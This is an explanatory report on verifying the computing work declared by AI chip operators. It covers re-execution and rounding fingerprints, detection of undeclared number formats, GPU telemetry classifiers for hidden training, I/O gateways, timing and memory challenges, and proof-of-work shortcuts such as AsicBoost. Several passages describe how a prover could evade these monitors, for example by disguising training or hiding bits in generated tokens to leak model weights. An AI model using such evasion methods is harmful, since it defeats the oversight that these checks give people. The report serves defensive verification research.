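An AI chip adds the parts of a long sum in an order that depends on the software, the shape of the matrices and the chip model, and that order can change the result. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) describes another cause of differing results in NVIDIA's matrix units, which cut off surplus digits in ways that vary between generations and that NVIDIA doesn't document. The general-purpose cores follow a public standard, and their multiply-add instruction gives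 the same bits on every generation.

In text generation, a tiny numerical difference can change one token, which may then change the rest of the answer. Karvonen and colleagues cite a test in which a large model answered the same prompt 1,000 times, with no deliberate randomness, and gave 80 different answers. One reason is that the order in which a server adds numbers can depend on how many requests it is handling.

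But most of this variation is repeatable. The blog post *How a bug of AI hardware may become a feature for AI* reports tests of dozens of inference set-ups, nearly all of which gave identical bits when the settings stayed the same. A prover can therefore make its work reproducible by recording the settings, including which requests it processed together. Baker and colleagues find a fairly simple remedy for each of six causes of variation in inference. Their simplest remedy for rounding differences is to convert the model to integers, because integer sums are the same in any order.

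### What the differences reveal

If each set-up has its own rounding pattern, the pattern is evidence of how the prover did the work. The table shows which changes a verifier could detect by re-running the work, according to the blog post.

| Change in the prover's set-up | Detectable on the same chip model? | Detectable on a different chip model? |
|---|---|---|
| Method of shortening the model's numbers | Yes | Yes |
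| Algorithm for the attention step | Yes | Yes |
| Batch size while generating text | Yes | No |
| Splitting each layer across several chips | Yes | No |
| Batch size while reading the prompt | No | No |
| Placing whole layers on different chips | No | No |

A prover who understates the batch size used during generation gets credit for more time than the work took. A verifier with the same type of chip as the prover could catch this from the numerical results alone. With other chips, according to *How a bug of AI hardware may become a feature for AI*, the numerical differences caused by the change of hardware hide the difference caused by batch size. The post gives no error rates, and its author expects the method to need more engineering before anyone can use it.

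The verifier may be able to match the prover's results exactly without using the same chip model. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) uses specially designed inputs to work out how NVIDIA's matrix units round and in what order they add. It then reproduces the units' multiplications bit for bit on an ordinary processor, for three chip generations and three number formats (fp16, bf16 and fp8). *Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores* (2025) describes similar software models, which were corrected until they agreed with real chips on about 100,000 random inputs. With such software, the verifier can check results without relying on a chip that the maker could have tampered with, but the verifier still needs real chips to measure time and energy.

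An exact match would also be some evidence against unusual hardware. An array built for Strassen's algorithm adds numbers before it multiplies them, so its results would normally round differently from a standard chip's in floating point. The two give exactly the same answer in integer arithmetic. Converting models to integers, as Baker and colleagues suggest, would therefore make re-execution easier but remove this evidence.

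Numerical results can often identify the type of chip. *Hardware and Software Platform Inference* (2024) reports between 83.9% and 100% accuracy in telling GPU types apart when the tester has access to the AI model's internals. But rounding probably isn't unique to each GPU model, although *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) treats it as a signature that identifies the model, but not the individual GPU. *Generalized Methodology for Determining Numerical Features of Hardware Floating-Point Matrix Multipliers* (Khattak and Mikaitis, 2025) found that the matrix units of the RTX 3060, a consumer graphics card, have the same numerical features as the A100's. The RTX 3060 is much slower, so a verifier can't infer a chip's speed from the way it rounds.

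### Detection rates for an undeclared format

On an A100, a prover who declared fp16 inference but ran it in 4-bit could free up to three quarters of the credited time. Commercial providers have a similar incentive, because shorter number formats cost less to run. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) cites a test in which 11 of 31 commercial services running Meta's Llama models gave outputs statistically incompatible with the reference weights, though a shorter format is only one possible reason.

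*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) concludes that customers have no robust software method for catching a determined provider who substitutes a different model. A verifier under an agreement is in a better position because it can require the prover to hand over the random seeds and make the weights available for testing.

Karvonen and colleagues make use of the seeds. A language model gives every possible next token a score. The usual software adds random noise to each score and picks the token with the highest total. With the same seed, the verifier can add the same noise and calculate how far the prover's token falls short of its own:

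$$\delta = (\ell_v + T g_v) - (\ell_p + T g_p)$$

Here $\ell$ is the model's score for a token, $g$ is the noise, and $T$ is the temperature, which controls how much the noise counts. The subscript $v$ marks the verifier's token and $p$ the prover's. When the two tokens match, as they did more than 98% of the time, $\delta$ is zero. The verifier caps very large values of $\delta$ and averages the results over many tokens.

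The researchers tested three models of 8 to 30 billion parameters, using about a million tokens per set-up. They measured detection by the area under the curve (AUC), which is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for perfect separation, at a false-alarm rate of 1%. For 4-bit weights, the AUC exceeded 0.999 within 300 tokens. A subtler change, storing the model's working memory of the conversation in 8 bits, took roughly 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect, which a busy data-centre chip can produce in seconds. If the prover also hands over compressed copies of the model's internal values, two tokens are enough to detect 4-bit weights.

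These strong results depend on what the verifier accepts as honest variation. For the 30-billion-parameter model, one honest software package differed from the reference about as much as the 8-bit memory did, and the researchers left it out of their main comparison. Even without it, the standard method could reliably detect a small change in temperature on matching hardware, but not when the honest runs included different GPUs. The researchers also tried an evasion in which the prover adjusts the temperature to hide the short format. This defeated a simpler statistical test but not theirs, though a prover with more time might find a better evasion.

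The evidence for training is thinner. Baker and colleagues cite experiments in which random variation between honest training runs was small compared with the signs of cheating, but they describe the testing so far as limited.

A precise result also doesn't prove that the chip used a precise format, because software can emulate long formats on low-precision units. Argonne National Laboratory's *Evaluating FP64 and FP32 Emulation* reports that emulation speeds up 64-bit matrix multiplication by up to 13.2 times. The verifier can conclude that the prover's results are as accurate as the declared format requires, but it can't always tell which circuits produced them. Testing declared outputs also can't reveal the format of hidden work, because the prover never submits that work.

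### Overstated work

The declared total can be too high even if every segment the verifier checks is genuine. Baker and colleagues discuss ways to inflate the total, and the table lists each one with their answer.

| Overstatement | Check |
|---|---|
| Claiming a job more often than it ran | Search for exact and near duplicates, and expect the prover to reuse stored results where it reasonably can |
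| Submitting code with useless steps that never ran | Have a compiler and an AI model search the code for unused computations, and compare the trained model's performance with its declared compute |
| Declaring inference whose outputs were predictable without the full model | Require the model's intermediate values to match on re-execution |
| Claiming more recomputation than took place | Assume or impose a low ratio of hardware operations to model operations |

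The performance check relies on scaling laws, empirical trends that relate a model's performance to the compute and data used to train it. A model that performs like one trained with a tenth of the declared compute would be suspicious. But the trends are too imprecise to reveal modest padding, so verifiers have to rely mainly on inspecting the code.

Requiring intermediate values forces the prover to run the full model. However, a prover that had already predicted the text could run the model over it in a single pass, at several times the speed of normal generation. The check therefore confirms that the prover performed the operations, but not that they took as long as the verifier assumes.

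A prover might also fabricate a training record by joining pieces of different runs. Only the joins would be wrong, so random sampling would probably miss them. Baker and colleagues therefore favour testing every segment with methods that take little compute, such as a search for sudden jumps in the parameters. They would also require verifiably random starting values and data order, and test whether each checkpoint has memorised the data it was just trained on.

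### Telemetry from the chips

The verifier can re-run the declared work to learn what its physical trace should look like, then compare that with a recording of what the chips at the prover's site actually did. If the prover finished a segment early and spent the remaining time on something else, the total energy could still be normal, but the pattern over time would probably differ from that of a run that filled the whole period. Most published tests of such recordings cover only the easier task of identifying the general kind of work.

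In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used nine readings that NVIDIA's chips already provide to try to tell whether a chip was training a model. These include power, temperature, memory use, clock speeds and how busy the chip is. The readings contain none of the data or model parameters on the chip, and collecting them once per second doesn't measurably slow it.

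The researchers made 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, using up to eight GPUs at a time. Of these, 867 were training, 352 were inference, and 185 were other work such as simulations and cryptocurrency mining. In 421 of the training runs, they tried to disguise the training. Their software divides each recording into short windows, calculates 166 statistics for each window, including averages and measures of variability and repeating patterns, and feeds them to a classifier made of 400 decision trees.

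With 30-second windows, the classifier was right 98.2% of the time. It caught 98.9% of training and wrongly flagged 3.06% of everything else. At that rate, a cluster of 10,000 chips that did only inference would have about 300 flagged at any moment. The verifier could raise the alarm threshold but would then miss more training.

The 98.2% comes from tests in which the classifier had already learned from other runs with the same disguises. To see how it would handle a new disguise, Rahman and Tajdari removed one at a time from its training data:

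| Type of disguise | Detected by a classifier trained on no disguises | Detected by a classifier trained on the other disguises |
|---|---|---|
| Varying how hard the chip works | 6–96% | 59–100% |
| Using less memory or imitating other work | 0–91% | 80–100% |
| Mixing training with inference | 52–60% | 87–100% |
| Combining several disguises on one GPU | 19–100% | 98–100% |
| Spreading the disguise over several GPUs | 72–100% | 99.6–100% |
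| Exploiting knowledge of the classifier | Not tested | 43–87% |

Disguises in the last row evaded the previous version of the classifier up to 94% of the time. The 43% is for fine-tuning that changes only a few parameters, heavily diluted with inference. This is a poor way to train a large new model in secret, so the high detection rates on several GPUs are more relevant to an agreement about frontier AI. But eight GPUs are far fewer than the thousands used to train a frontier model, and the disguises used standard AI software. The researchers didn't test disguises that use custom low-level programs for the chip, which a state could write.

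Some disguises also left traces outside the GPU. On a desktop computer with a meter at the wall socket, ordinary AI and scientific work drew 68–80 W more than the GPU reported. For four of the disguises, the gap was 180–230 W because they kept the main processor busy. A verifier who compared the two readings would have noticed the larger gap.

The classifier separates training from everything else but does not count operations, which is its main limitation for compute accounting. If a prover declares one training run and secretly does a second, "training" is the correct label for both. It is more useful when the prover has declared only inference. The classifier is also unlikely to reveal an unusually efficient chip. In the version meant for deployment, the stage that separates training from inference ignores absolute levels of power, memory and clock speed, so that a prover can't fool it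 by imitating another chip's levels.

The readings could help more than the classifier because they include the clock speed, which the energy bound requires. All of this assumes that the prover can't falsify the counters, and a later section covers how chipmakers might ensure that.

### Network traffic

Traffic between chips reveals more than power draw because it contains the programs and numbers the chips are working with. Baker and colleagues consider tapping either the links of individual chips or the links between servers. The chip links carry terabytes per second and would be very hard to modify, while the server links carry about a tenth as much and reveal less. Either tap could fill a one-terabyte drive in 0.1 to 10 seconds, so the verifier would have to process the data immediately or keep only random samples. No one yet knows how to prove from such data that a cluster ran only its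 declared code.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026), a proposal from Oxford, puts the taps at the edge of the data centre instead. All traffic between the data centre and the outside world would pass through a gateway. The gateway overwrites parts of each packet's header that could carry a hidden message, using random values that the two parties generate together. It releases packets on a fixed schedule so that their timing can't carry a message either. It then hashes the contents and sends the verifier only the hashes. A passive optical splitter gives the prover a copy of everything the verifier receives.

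The verifier can later demand the data behind any hash. A separate, guarded facility then re-runs the work and checks whether the recorded inputs lead to the recorded outputs. The prover can't invent requests afterwards, because the hashes fix what passed through the gateway and when. Outputs that left the building faster than reference chips could produce them would also be evidence of better hardware, though a careful prover would delay them.

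The gateway is meant to stop the results of hidden work, such as the parameters of a secretly trained model, from leaving the data centre. It doesn't prevent the hidden work itself, but it gives the verifier some protection that doesn't depend on knowing how fast the chips are.

No one has built the device yet, so there are no measured detection rates, only estimates of how much could leak. The largest leak is in the text the models generate. Re-execution has to tolerate small numerical differences, and a prover could use that tolerance to hide about 0.1 bits in each token. For 200,000 chips each producing 2,000 tokens per second, Cankaya and colleagues calculate a leak of 40 million bits per second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in under three days. At the same output per chip, the example cluster of 10,000 chips would need about 46 days. Exact re-execution could reduce this leak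 to almost nothing. Faked hardware failures could leak only about 1,000 bits per day from the 200,000-chip cluster.

Even with a perfect gateway, a prover could train a secret model, use it inside the data centre to answer important questions, and send out only the conclusions, which might be a few sentences long. Cankaya and colleagues acknowledge this and say the verifier also needs checks on how much computing the cluster does.

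### What a reference chip of the same model can miss

A reference chip of the same model has the same fixed features as the prover's chip. If a feature is active in both chips, it doesn't distort the timing of the declared work. For example, if every chip of that model has a large cache, the verifier's run benefits from it too, and the measured time is correct.

Re-running declared work can miss a feature that only the prover knows how to turn on. Suppose the maker has given every chip a hidden mode that doubles its speed and halves its energy per operation. The verifier re-runs a segment in normal mode and measures 7,200 chip-hours, but the prover needed only 3,600. The hidden mode needn't change the rounding, so the results can match bit for bit. The prover can use the other 3,600 chip-hours for an equal amount of hidden work of the same kind, and the total energy will still match what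 the verifier expects. If both jobs are training runs with a similar structure, even the power pattern might look right. Baker and colleagues warn that learning a workload's signature from reference hardware may fail if the hardware has a backdoor.

A hidden mode needs some kind of trigger. If network taps record samples of the low-level programs sent to the chips, the verifier can re-run those programs and check that each instruction works as documented, as Baker and colleagues propose. This might expose a secret instruction used as a trigger, but it would miss a trigger in the prover's firmware.

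A reference chip from a different maker wouldn't have the same hidden mode unless the two makers were colluding. It gives the verifier an independent check on the results and a second estimate of how efficiently the declared work can run. Suppose this chip has the same peak rate as the A100 and finishes the segment in 5,200 chip-hours. The verifier would then have reason to doubt the prover's figure of 7,200, but couldn't tell that the true figure was 3,600, because the reference chip's speed doesn't limit how fast the prover's chip can be. The verifier would also lose the numerical evidence of batch size, which is visible only on matching hardware.

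An independent measurement of the peak rate sets a limit. If a laboratory opened one of the prover's chips and found twice as many multipliers as the data sheet implied, the verifier could reduce the credit for the segment from 7,200 chip-hours to 3,600. An ordinary A100 has some disabled processor blocks, and counting them as usable would reduce the credit to about 6,100 chip-hours. An honest prover would then be unable to account for about 16% of its chip-hours unless it could prove that those blocks don't work.

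## Timing challenges that occupy the chip

Re-running declared work doesn't show whether the prover's chip finished it early and used the remaining time for something else. A verifier could instead occupy the chip by sending the prover an unpredictable task that a chip doing nothing else can only just finish by a deadline. If the right answer arrives on time, the chip had no time for undeclared work.

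Like re-execution, an on-time answer proves only a minimum amount of work, so the verifier still needs an upper bound on the chip's speed. Challenges also take chip time that an honest operator wants for its own work. Continuous challenges would therefore suit chips that an agreement requires to be idle, while the verifier could challenge working chips only occasionally.

### Three kinds of task

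*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, by Monfared and colleagues, describes challenges that a verifier can set for an AI chip without trusting the chip or its server. Each challenge includes a *salt*, a fresh random number that the prover has to use in the calculation, so the prover can't calculate answers in advance or reuse old ones.

In the hashing task, the chip tries one input after another until the hash of the salt and the input falls below a target. Each attempt has the same small chance of success, so the average number of attempts depends only on the target.

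The sequential task starts with a number $g$ and squares it $T$ times, keeping only the remainder after division by a large number $N$:

$$y = g^{2^T} \bmod N.$$

Each squaring needs the result of the one before, so extra processors can't share the work in one chain. A single chain would leave most of a GPU idle, so the researchers ran 128 or 256 chains at once. $N$ is the product of two secret primes. Anyone who knows them can skip most of the squarings, so the verifier should choose $N$ itself.

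In the matrix task, the salt determines two large random matrices $A$ and $B$. The chip calculates their product $C$, hashes it, and repeats this with new matrices until a hash falls below the target. To check a product, the verifier picks a random vector $r$ of zeros and ones and compares $A(Br)$ with $Cr$. A wrong product passes one comparison with probability at most 1/2, so it passes all five with probability at most 1/32. For the matrices in the tests, which are 32,768 elements wide, five comparisons take about 2,000 times fewer operations than the multiplication.

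The matrix task has a weakness if the chip uses floating-point numbers. Even correctly computed products then contain rounding errors, so the verifier must accept any $C$ that is close enough. A prover could calculate one product, then keep changing the last digit of one entry and rehashing until a hash fell below the target. This would take one multiplication instead of the thousand or so that the target was meant to require. Exact integer arithmetic, which Monfared and colleagues mention as a remedy for rounding errors, would close most of this loophole, though the verifier should then make more than five comparisons.

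A challenge also occupies only the circuits it uses. The squarings run on a GPU's general-purpose cores, not on the matrix units that do nearly all the arithmetic in AI training. A prover might therefore run hidden training alongside the squarings, although the two would compete for power and memory. A verifier worried about training should prefer the matrix task.

Monfared and colleagues tested the hashing and sequential tasks on an NVIDIA T4, a small, older data-centre GPU, and the matrix task on an H100. When a language model ran on the same chip, the answers came later, and larger models generally caused longer delays. None of the tests involved a chip faster than the verifier expected. The researchers set no formal thresholds and reported no rates of false alarms or missed violations. They describe the challenges as indicators of activity, not cryptographic proof.

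Their threat model also allows another GPU of the same model to answer the challenge. Compute accounting can't allow this, because an undeclared spare chip could then answer for a declared one. Alpay and Alpay propose tying each reply to the memory timings of a particular chip, so that the verifier would detect a substitute. A prover that had recorded those timings might be able to send the recording along with the substitute's answer.

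### From a loose deadline to free time

A chip that is $g$ times as fast as the deadline assumes is free for a fraction $1 - 1/g$ of the time, as with credited chip-hours. A chip that is 1.2 times as fast is free for about 17% of every interval. An A100 with its disabled processor blocks turned on would have almost that advantage. If all 10,000 chips in the example cluster were 1.2 times as fast as an A100, they could answer every challenge for a month and still perform up to $1.6\times10^{24}$ undeclared fp16 operations. Even an ordinary chip might gain time on the matrix task by using Strassen's algorithm, one level of which would free up to an eighth of the interval.

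The verifier also has to allow for slow networks and slow chips, or it will accuse honest operators. Let $T$ be the time that an average honest chip needs, $v$ the allowance for slower chips and $d$ the allowance for network delay. The deadline is then

$$D = T(1+v) + d,$$

and a prover with an actual network delay of $d_0$ has a free share of

$$1 - \frac{T/g + d_0}{D}.$$

An allowance of 5% for slower chips seems reasonable, because the clock of the A100 in the energy measurements by Kimpson and colleagues varied by about that much. The table assumes this figure, a network allowance of 50 milliseconds, and an actual delay of 1 millisecond. The gap between the last two is realistic for a dishonest prover. Alpay and Alpay point out that a host can always add delay, so a prover could make its connection look slow when the verifier sets the allowance. (Their own nearest measuring point had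 a round-trip time of 0.79 milliseconds.)

| Time an average chip needs | Deadline | Free share, ordinary chip | Free share, chip 1.2 times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 0.155 s | 35% | 46% |
| 1 s | 1.10 s | 9% | 24% |
| 60 s | 63.05 s | 5% | 21% |

Longer tasks make the network allowance unimportant but don't help with the other two sources of free time. They also give the prover more slack to send the task to another machine and get the answer back. If a task takes 60 seconds and the deadline allows three more, that machine could be on another continent. A verifier with its own device inside the data centre could use short tasks and a network allowance close to zero.

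Hashing and matrix puzzles need a further allowance because the time to find a solution is random. It follows an exponential distribution, in which very short and very long times are both common, so the verifier has to add up many solutions. If $\lambda$ is the lowest acceptable number of solutions per second and $S_n$ the total time for $n$ solutions, Monfared and colleagues accept the result if

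$$S_n \le \frac{\chi^2_{2n,\,1-\alpha}}{2\lambda} + n\,t_0.$$

Here $\alpha$ is the chance of rejecting a chip that runs exactly at the lowest acceptable rate, $t_0$ is the network delay per challenge, and $\chi^2_{2n,1-\alpha}$ is a value from a standard statistical table. For $n = 20$ solutions, about the recommended minimum, and $\alpha = 5\%$, the limit is 39% above the average time. A prover could divert 28% of its chip to other work and still pass about half the time. With 1,000 solutions, it could divert only 5% and pass about as often. The sequential task mostly avoids this problem because it has a fixed number of squarings and its times varied far less in the tests.

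The verifier might tighten the deadline by timing each chip beforehand. But a prover with a fast chip could slow it down during that test, then hold back each later answer until just before the deadline.

### The margin in timing-based attestation

The idea of proving something by a deadline comes from *software-based attestation*, which checks, without special security hardware, that a computer is running an unmodified program. In early systems such as SWATT (2004) and Pioneer (2005), the computer calculates a checksum over its own program code, in an order that depends on a random challenge. To return the right checksum, a modified program has to redirect some of its memory reads to a clean copy of the code, and the extra instructions make its answer late.

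*Remote Attestation* (2021), a literature review, lists the assumptions behind this approach. The computer under test must have no help from other devices, the checksum program must already be as fast as possible, and extra processors must not be able to share the work. The computer must also be at most one network hop from the verifier.

*SAGE* (Ivanov, Rothenberger et al., 2022) applied the method to GPUs. Its checksum program reached 99% of an A100's peak instruction rate. Over 100 runs, the program took 0.4941 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 0.0009 seconds. The alarm threshold was set 2.5 standard deviations above the average, at 0.4964 seconds. Adding one useless instruction to a loop of 428 instructions raised the average to 0.4977 seconds, and even the fastest reported time, 0.4966 seconds, exceeded the threshold.

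These figures show how tight a deadline can be when the verifier knows the chip. The margin between the average and the threshold is about 0.5%, a tenth of the 5% in the table above. But on a chip just 0.3% faster, the modified program's average time would fall back to the threshold, and a chip 1.2 times as fast would have time for dozens of extra instructions in every loop. Ivanov and colleagues assume that the verifier knows the GPU's model, number of cores and clock speed, and that the hardware is genuine. In compute verification, these are among the facts in dispute. The tests also used only one A100, so they don't show how much the time varies between chips.

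Keeping even a known chip fully occupied is hard. The 99% figure comes from a version of the program without one of its defences, code that rewrites itself as it runs. With that defence, the chip spent much of its time waiting for instructions and reached only 75% of its peak, which leaves capacity that an attacker could use. Adding an inner loop raised this to 100%, but checking one answer then took 497 seconds on the faster of two servers, compared with the 12.4 seconds the GPU took to calculate it.

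### How much faster could an adversary be?

Cryptographers have tried to quantify an adversary's hardware advantage. A *verifiable delay function* (VDF) is a calculation that takes a fixed number of sequential steps and yields a proof that anyone can check quickly. The repeated squaring described above is one example.

VDFs attracted interest as a way for a blockchain to generate public random numbers. In Ethereum, participants contribute values one after another, and the last participant can try several values and pick the one whose result it prefers. If a VDF delays the result long enough, the last participant has to commit to a value before learning the result. This works only if nobody can calculate the function much faster than everyone else, so the designers assume a maximum speed-up, $A_{\max}$, for an attacker's hardware.

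A common choice for $A_{\max}$ is 10. *About VDFs*, by Supranational, a company that designs chips for this purpose, gives the same limit. *Towards Secure Decentralized Applications and Consensus Protocols in Blockchains* (2025) calls 10 a reasonable estimate, based on overclocking records for ordinary processors. Those records are weak evidence because the top speed of an existing processor is little guide to the speed of a circuit designed for one function.

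Ethereum's early plans relied on narrowing the speed gap by giving honest participants a fast chip too. Rough estimates put the cost of a public chip that would keep the speed ratio within 10 for five years at $20–30 million. Developers also held public competitions to find the fastest designs. Jane Street's *Really Low Latency Multipliers and Cryptographic Puzzles* describes a winning multiplier that gives each 16-bit section of a long number a spare bit, so that carries need to travel only to the neighbouring section. Reconfigurable chips can do this extremely efficiently, but GPUs and ordinary processors can't.

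A blockchain can tolerate a tenfold speed advantage by making the delay ten times as long. Lengthening the task doesn't help a verifier, because a prover that can answer ten times as fast as the deadline assumes still has 90% of every interval free for other work.

Ethereum researchers later aimed for a smaller ratio. *MinRoot* (Khovratovich, Maller and Tiwari, 2022) proposed a function meant to limit the attacker's speed-up to a factor of 2, and offered bounties for related cryptanalysis. In April 2023, the Ethereum Foundation invited cryptographers to examine the function, and they refuted the claimed limit within three days.

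MinRoot repeatedly takes fifth roots of 256-bit numbers, modulo a prime. The standard method needs about 256 sequential squarings for each root. The attack uses the fact that the fifth root of a product is the product of the fifth roots. The attacker calculates the roots of many small primes in advance. To find the root of a new number, the attacker multiplies it by many known fifth powers in parallel until one product factors into small primes, then looks up their roots and combines them.

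*Analysis of MinRoot* (Leurent, Mennink and colleagues, 2023) estimates a speed-up of 20 with about 540 million processors, each the size of one multiplier circuit. The estimate ignores the time the processors need to communicate. *Cryptanalysis of Algebraic Verifiable Delay Functions* (Biryukov, Fisch and colleagues, 2024) gives speed-ups of 3.7 to 42 for attacks based on the same idea, and says it is unclear whether anyone could build the machines.

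Better engineering might have broken the limit without any new mathematics. According to Biryukov and colleagues, the team behind the first MinRoot chip thought that a more careful layout, a newer manufacturing process and similar changes could make the chip up to three times as fast. A prover that needed only a third of the time the verifier allowed would have the other two thirds free.

After the attack, Herold, Kadianakis and colleagues advised against using VDFs in Ethereum for the time being (*Statement regarding the public report on the analysis of MinRoot*). They wrote that researchers had few tested ways to design or attack such functions, and little experience of how far massive parallelism could speed up even basic calculations.

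The attack doesn't apply directly to the repeated squaring in the GPU challenges, which is a separate construction. Attacks that rely on massive parallelism also matter less there, because the verifier sends enough chains to keep the whole GPU busy. A prover that sped up each chain with millions of extra processors would use far more hardware than it freed.

A chip designed for squaring large numbers is a more serious threat. A prover could install some beside its AI chips, use them to answer all the challenges, and keep the AI chips free. Monfared and colleagues suggest tuning the size of the numbers and the length of the chains to favour GPUs, but they didn't test this against specialised hardware. The matrix task is harder to delegate, because a chip that is better at multiplying matrices is probably also a better AI chip, and the prover would have a use for it elsewhere.

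The prover's budget matters too. *Economic Security of VDF-Based Randomness Beacons* argues that a mathematically sound VDF can still fail if an attacker would profit from buying faster hardware. A state that wants to train a frontier model in secret could probably justify a much larger budget than someone trying to manipulate a blockchain, so a verifier shouldn't reuse $A_{\max} = 10$ as a safe upper limit. The verifier would have to measure how fast the prover's chips can be, as described earlier, and look for other machines on the site that could answer the challenges in their place.

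### Filling the memory

A prover can also evade occasional computing challenges by pausing its hidden training when one arrives, answering on time, and then resuming. The hidden model can stay in the chip's memory throughout.

Monfared and colleagues therefore propose a challenge in which the verifier first fills most of the chip's memory with random data, which the prover can't compress. At an unpredictable moment, the verifier sends a fresh random number, and the chip must compute a hash that reads the stored data in an order nobody could know in advance. If the prover has moved the data to the server's main memory to make room for something else, the chip has to fetch it over a slower connection and the answer comes late.

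With 60 gigabytes of data on an H100, the delay was more than 350 milliseconds. This is large compared with ordinary network delays, so the deadline can be fairly loose. Faster arithmetic wouldn't help the prover much, because the speed of the connection determines most of the delay. But the measurements covered only data in the server's main memory, and data in a neighbouring GPU's memory might arrive much faster.

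The wait between challenges is random, with every length from 0 to 120 seconds equally likely. A prover that moved the data out for ten seconds after each challenge would have a 1-in-12 chance of being caught each time. Its chance of going undetected 50 times in a row would be about 1%.

The memory challenge shows that the data were in place when the chip answered, and its random timing makes it likely that they were also there between challenges. It gives almost no information about what the chip's arithmetic units were doing. In the researchers' ten-minute tests with a language model running, the three continuous computing tasks noticeably increased power draw and slowed the model, while the memory challenge had a negligible effect on both. This low overhead benefits an honest operator, but the challenge would interfere just as little with a hidden workload that fitted in the remaining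 memory.

The remaining memory can be enough for a large model if the prover has many chips. An H100 usually has 80 gigabytes, so the challenge leaves about 20. Training typically takes around 16 bytes of memory per parameter, plus space for intermediate results, so one chip could train a model with at most about a billion parameters. But developers routinely divide a model among many chips. Across 10,000 H100s, the free memory would total 200 terabytes, more than ten times the 16 terabytes needed for a trillion parameters. If the chips had more memory than the verifier believed, the prover would have even more room.

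The verifier could fill the rest of the memory as well, but an honest operator would then have nowhere to put its own models. SAGE covers the time between challenges differently. Once the checksum has shown that the GPU is running the verifier's code, that code starts the operator's program and holds the processing resources the program doesn't need, so nothing else can use them. This protection depends on the checksum's deadline, and a chip that is slightly faster than the verifier believes can cheat and still meet it.

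## Using proofs of work that special hardware cannot cheapen

A deadline protects the verifier only if the prover has no hardware that can do the task much faster than expected. The verifier could look for a task on which special hardware gains very little, instead of guessing how fast such hardware could be. Cryptocurrency designers have looked for such tasks for more than a decade. Their systems rely on *proofs of work*, results that anyone can check quickly but that nobody could plausibly produce without a certain amount of computation. Bitcoin rewards the miner who finds the next valid result, so miners profit from any way to do the same work with less hardware or energy, and profit most if their rivals don't know about it.

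### A shortcut in Bitcoin's hash

A Bitcoin miner collects transactions into a block and searches for a version of the block's 80-byte header whose hash falls below a target. It tries one header after another, mostly by changing a 4-byte counter, the *nonce*. The hash function, SHA-256, processes its input in chunks of 64 bytes, so the header spreads over two chunks:

| Chunk | Contents |
|---|---|
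| First | Version number, hash of the previous block, first 28 bytes of the Merkle root |
| Second | Last 4 bytes of the Merkle root, time, difficulty, nonce, padding |

The Merkle root is a hash that summarises all the transactions in the block.

SHA-256 handles each chunk in two steps. An *expander* stretches the chunk into a list of 64 words, and a *compressor* mixes these words into a running state. The first chunk doesn't contain the nonce, so the miner processes it once and keeps the resulting state. For each new nonce, the miner expands and compresses the second chunk. Bitcoin applies SHA-256 twice, so the miner also has to expand and compress the output of the first hash.

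In 2016, a method called AsicBoost removed part of this work. Hanke (2016), in *AsicBoost A Speedup for Bitcoin Mining*, points out that the expander for the second chunk doesn't use the state left by the first. A miner can therefore prepare several headers that differ only in the first chunk, expand the second chunk once for each nonce, and use the expansion for all of them. If the four steps take equal amounts of work and $n$ headers share a second chunk, the saving is

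$$\frac{1}{4}\times\frac{n-1}{n}.$$

The saving is 12.5% for two headers and 20% for five, and it cannot exceed 25%. With a saving of 20%, the same resources yield 1.25 times as many attempts. These figures exclude the work of finding suitable headers. Hanke, a co-inventor of the method, had applied for a patent on it.

A chip can achieve the saving by sharing one expander among several cores, which reduces its area and energy use. Alternatively, each core can keep its own expander and try several headers for each nonce, so the expander switches less often and uses less energy. An inspector counting circuits in this second design would find as many expanders as in an ordinary chip.

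To make the second chunks match, the miner needs Merkle roots that agree in their last four bytes. It can generate new roots by reordering the transactions, and keep the ones that match. The published block contains only the winning header, and many transaction orders are valid, so the block doesn't have to show that the miner used AsicBoost. An observer could look for orders that standard mining software is unlikely to produce, but an unusual order would be weak evidence because a miner could have other reasons for it.

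A rule that fixed the order would make matching roots harder to find but not impossible, because a miner can also change the root by altering a field in the block's first transaction. Hanke mentions proposals that would instead have let miners choose some bits in the first chunk that are currently always zero. Every miner could then use the shortcut with almost no extra work, and nobody would gain an advantage from using it in secret.

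The case shows that adding up the known optimisations can underestimate a prover's advantage. SHA-256 is a public standard, and miners had large sums at stake. Yet according to a 2013 thesis that Hanke cites, all the optimisations it examined gave a combined gain of 7%, about a third of what AsicBoost added three years later. AsicBoost depends on the miner's freedom to choose most of the header, so a verifier who uses hashing as a challenge can prevent it by fixing every byte except the nonce.

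### Functions that need a lot of memory

A 25% gain is small compared with the gain from running Bitcoin's hash on a purpose-built chip (an ASIC) instead of a GPU. The Ethereum proposal *EIP-1057* puts that gain at about 1,000 times. For each simple step of the hash, a GPU has to fetch and decode an instruction, read its inputs from registers and write the result back. An ASIC's fixed circuit needs only a few transistors and wires for the same step.

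*Memory-hard* functions are meant to narrow this gap by making memory the main cost. A chip designer can strip a GPU's arithmetic down to almost nothing, but can't easily make memory that is much better than the memory on a good graphics card. The proposal gives the following rough estimates of the advantage an ASIC could have over ordinary hardware:

| Function | Memory required | Estimated advantage |
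|---|---|---|
| SHA-256 (Bitcoin) | Almost none | 1,000 |
| scrypt (as Litecoin uses it) | 32–128 kilobytes | 1,000 |
| Equihash | About 150 megabytes | 100 |
| CryptoNight | 2 megabytes | 50 |
| Ethash (Ethereum at the time) | A dataset too large to fit on the chip | 2 |

As its row in the table shows, scrypt gives no more protection than SHA-256, because the few dozen kilobytes it needs fit easily on a chip beside the arithmetic circuits. The amount of memory doesn't determine the protection by itself, though. Equihash needs far more memory than CryptoNight, but a custom circuit can do Equihash's sorting and comparing extremely quickly. Ethash repeatedly reads from random places in a large dataset, so its speed depends mainly on the connection to external memory. An Ethash ASIC still uses less power than a GPU because it contains little more than that connection.

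These numbers are estimates of potential gains rather than measurements. They come from people who were promoting a replacement for Ethash and so had a reason to make the alternatives look weak.

### Programs that keep changing

The designers of the replacement, ProgPoW, argue instead that no puzzle can fully resist special hardware, because a GPU is itself a special-purpose chip and someone can always build a version with fewer functions. The best a designer can do is choose a puzzle that uses nearly everything in a common chip, so that there is little to leave out.

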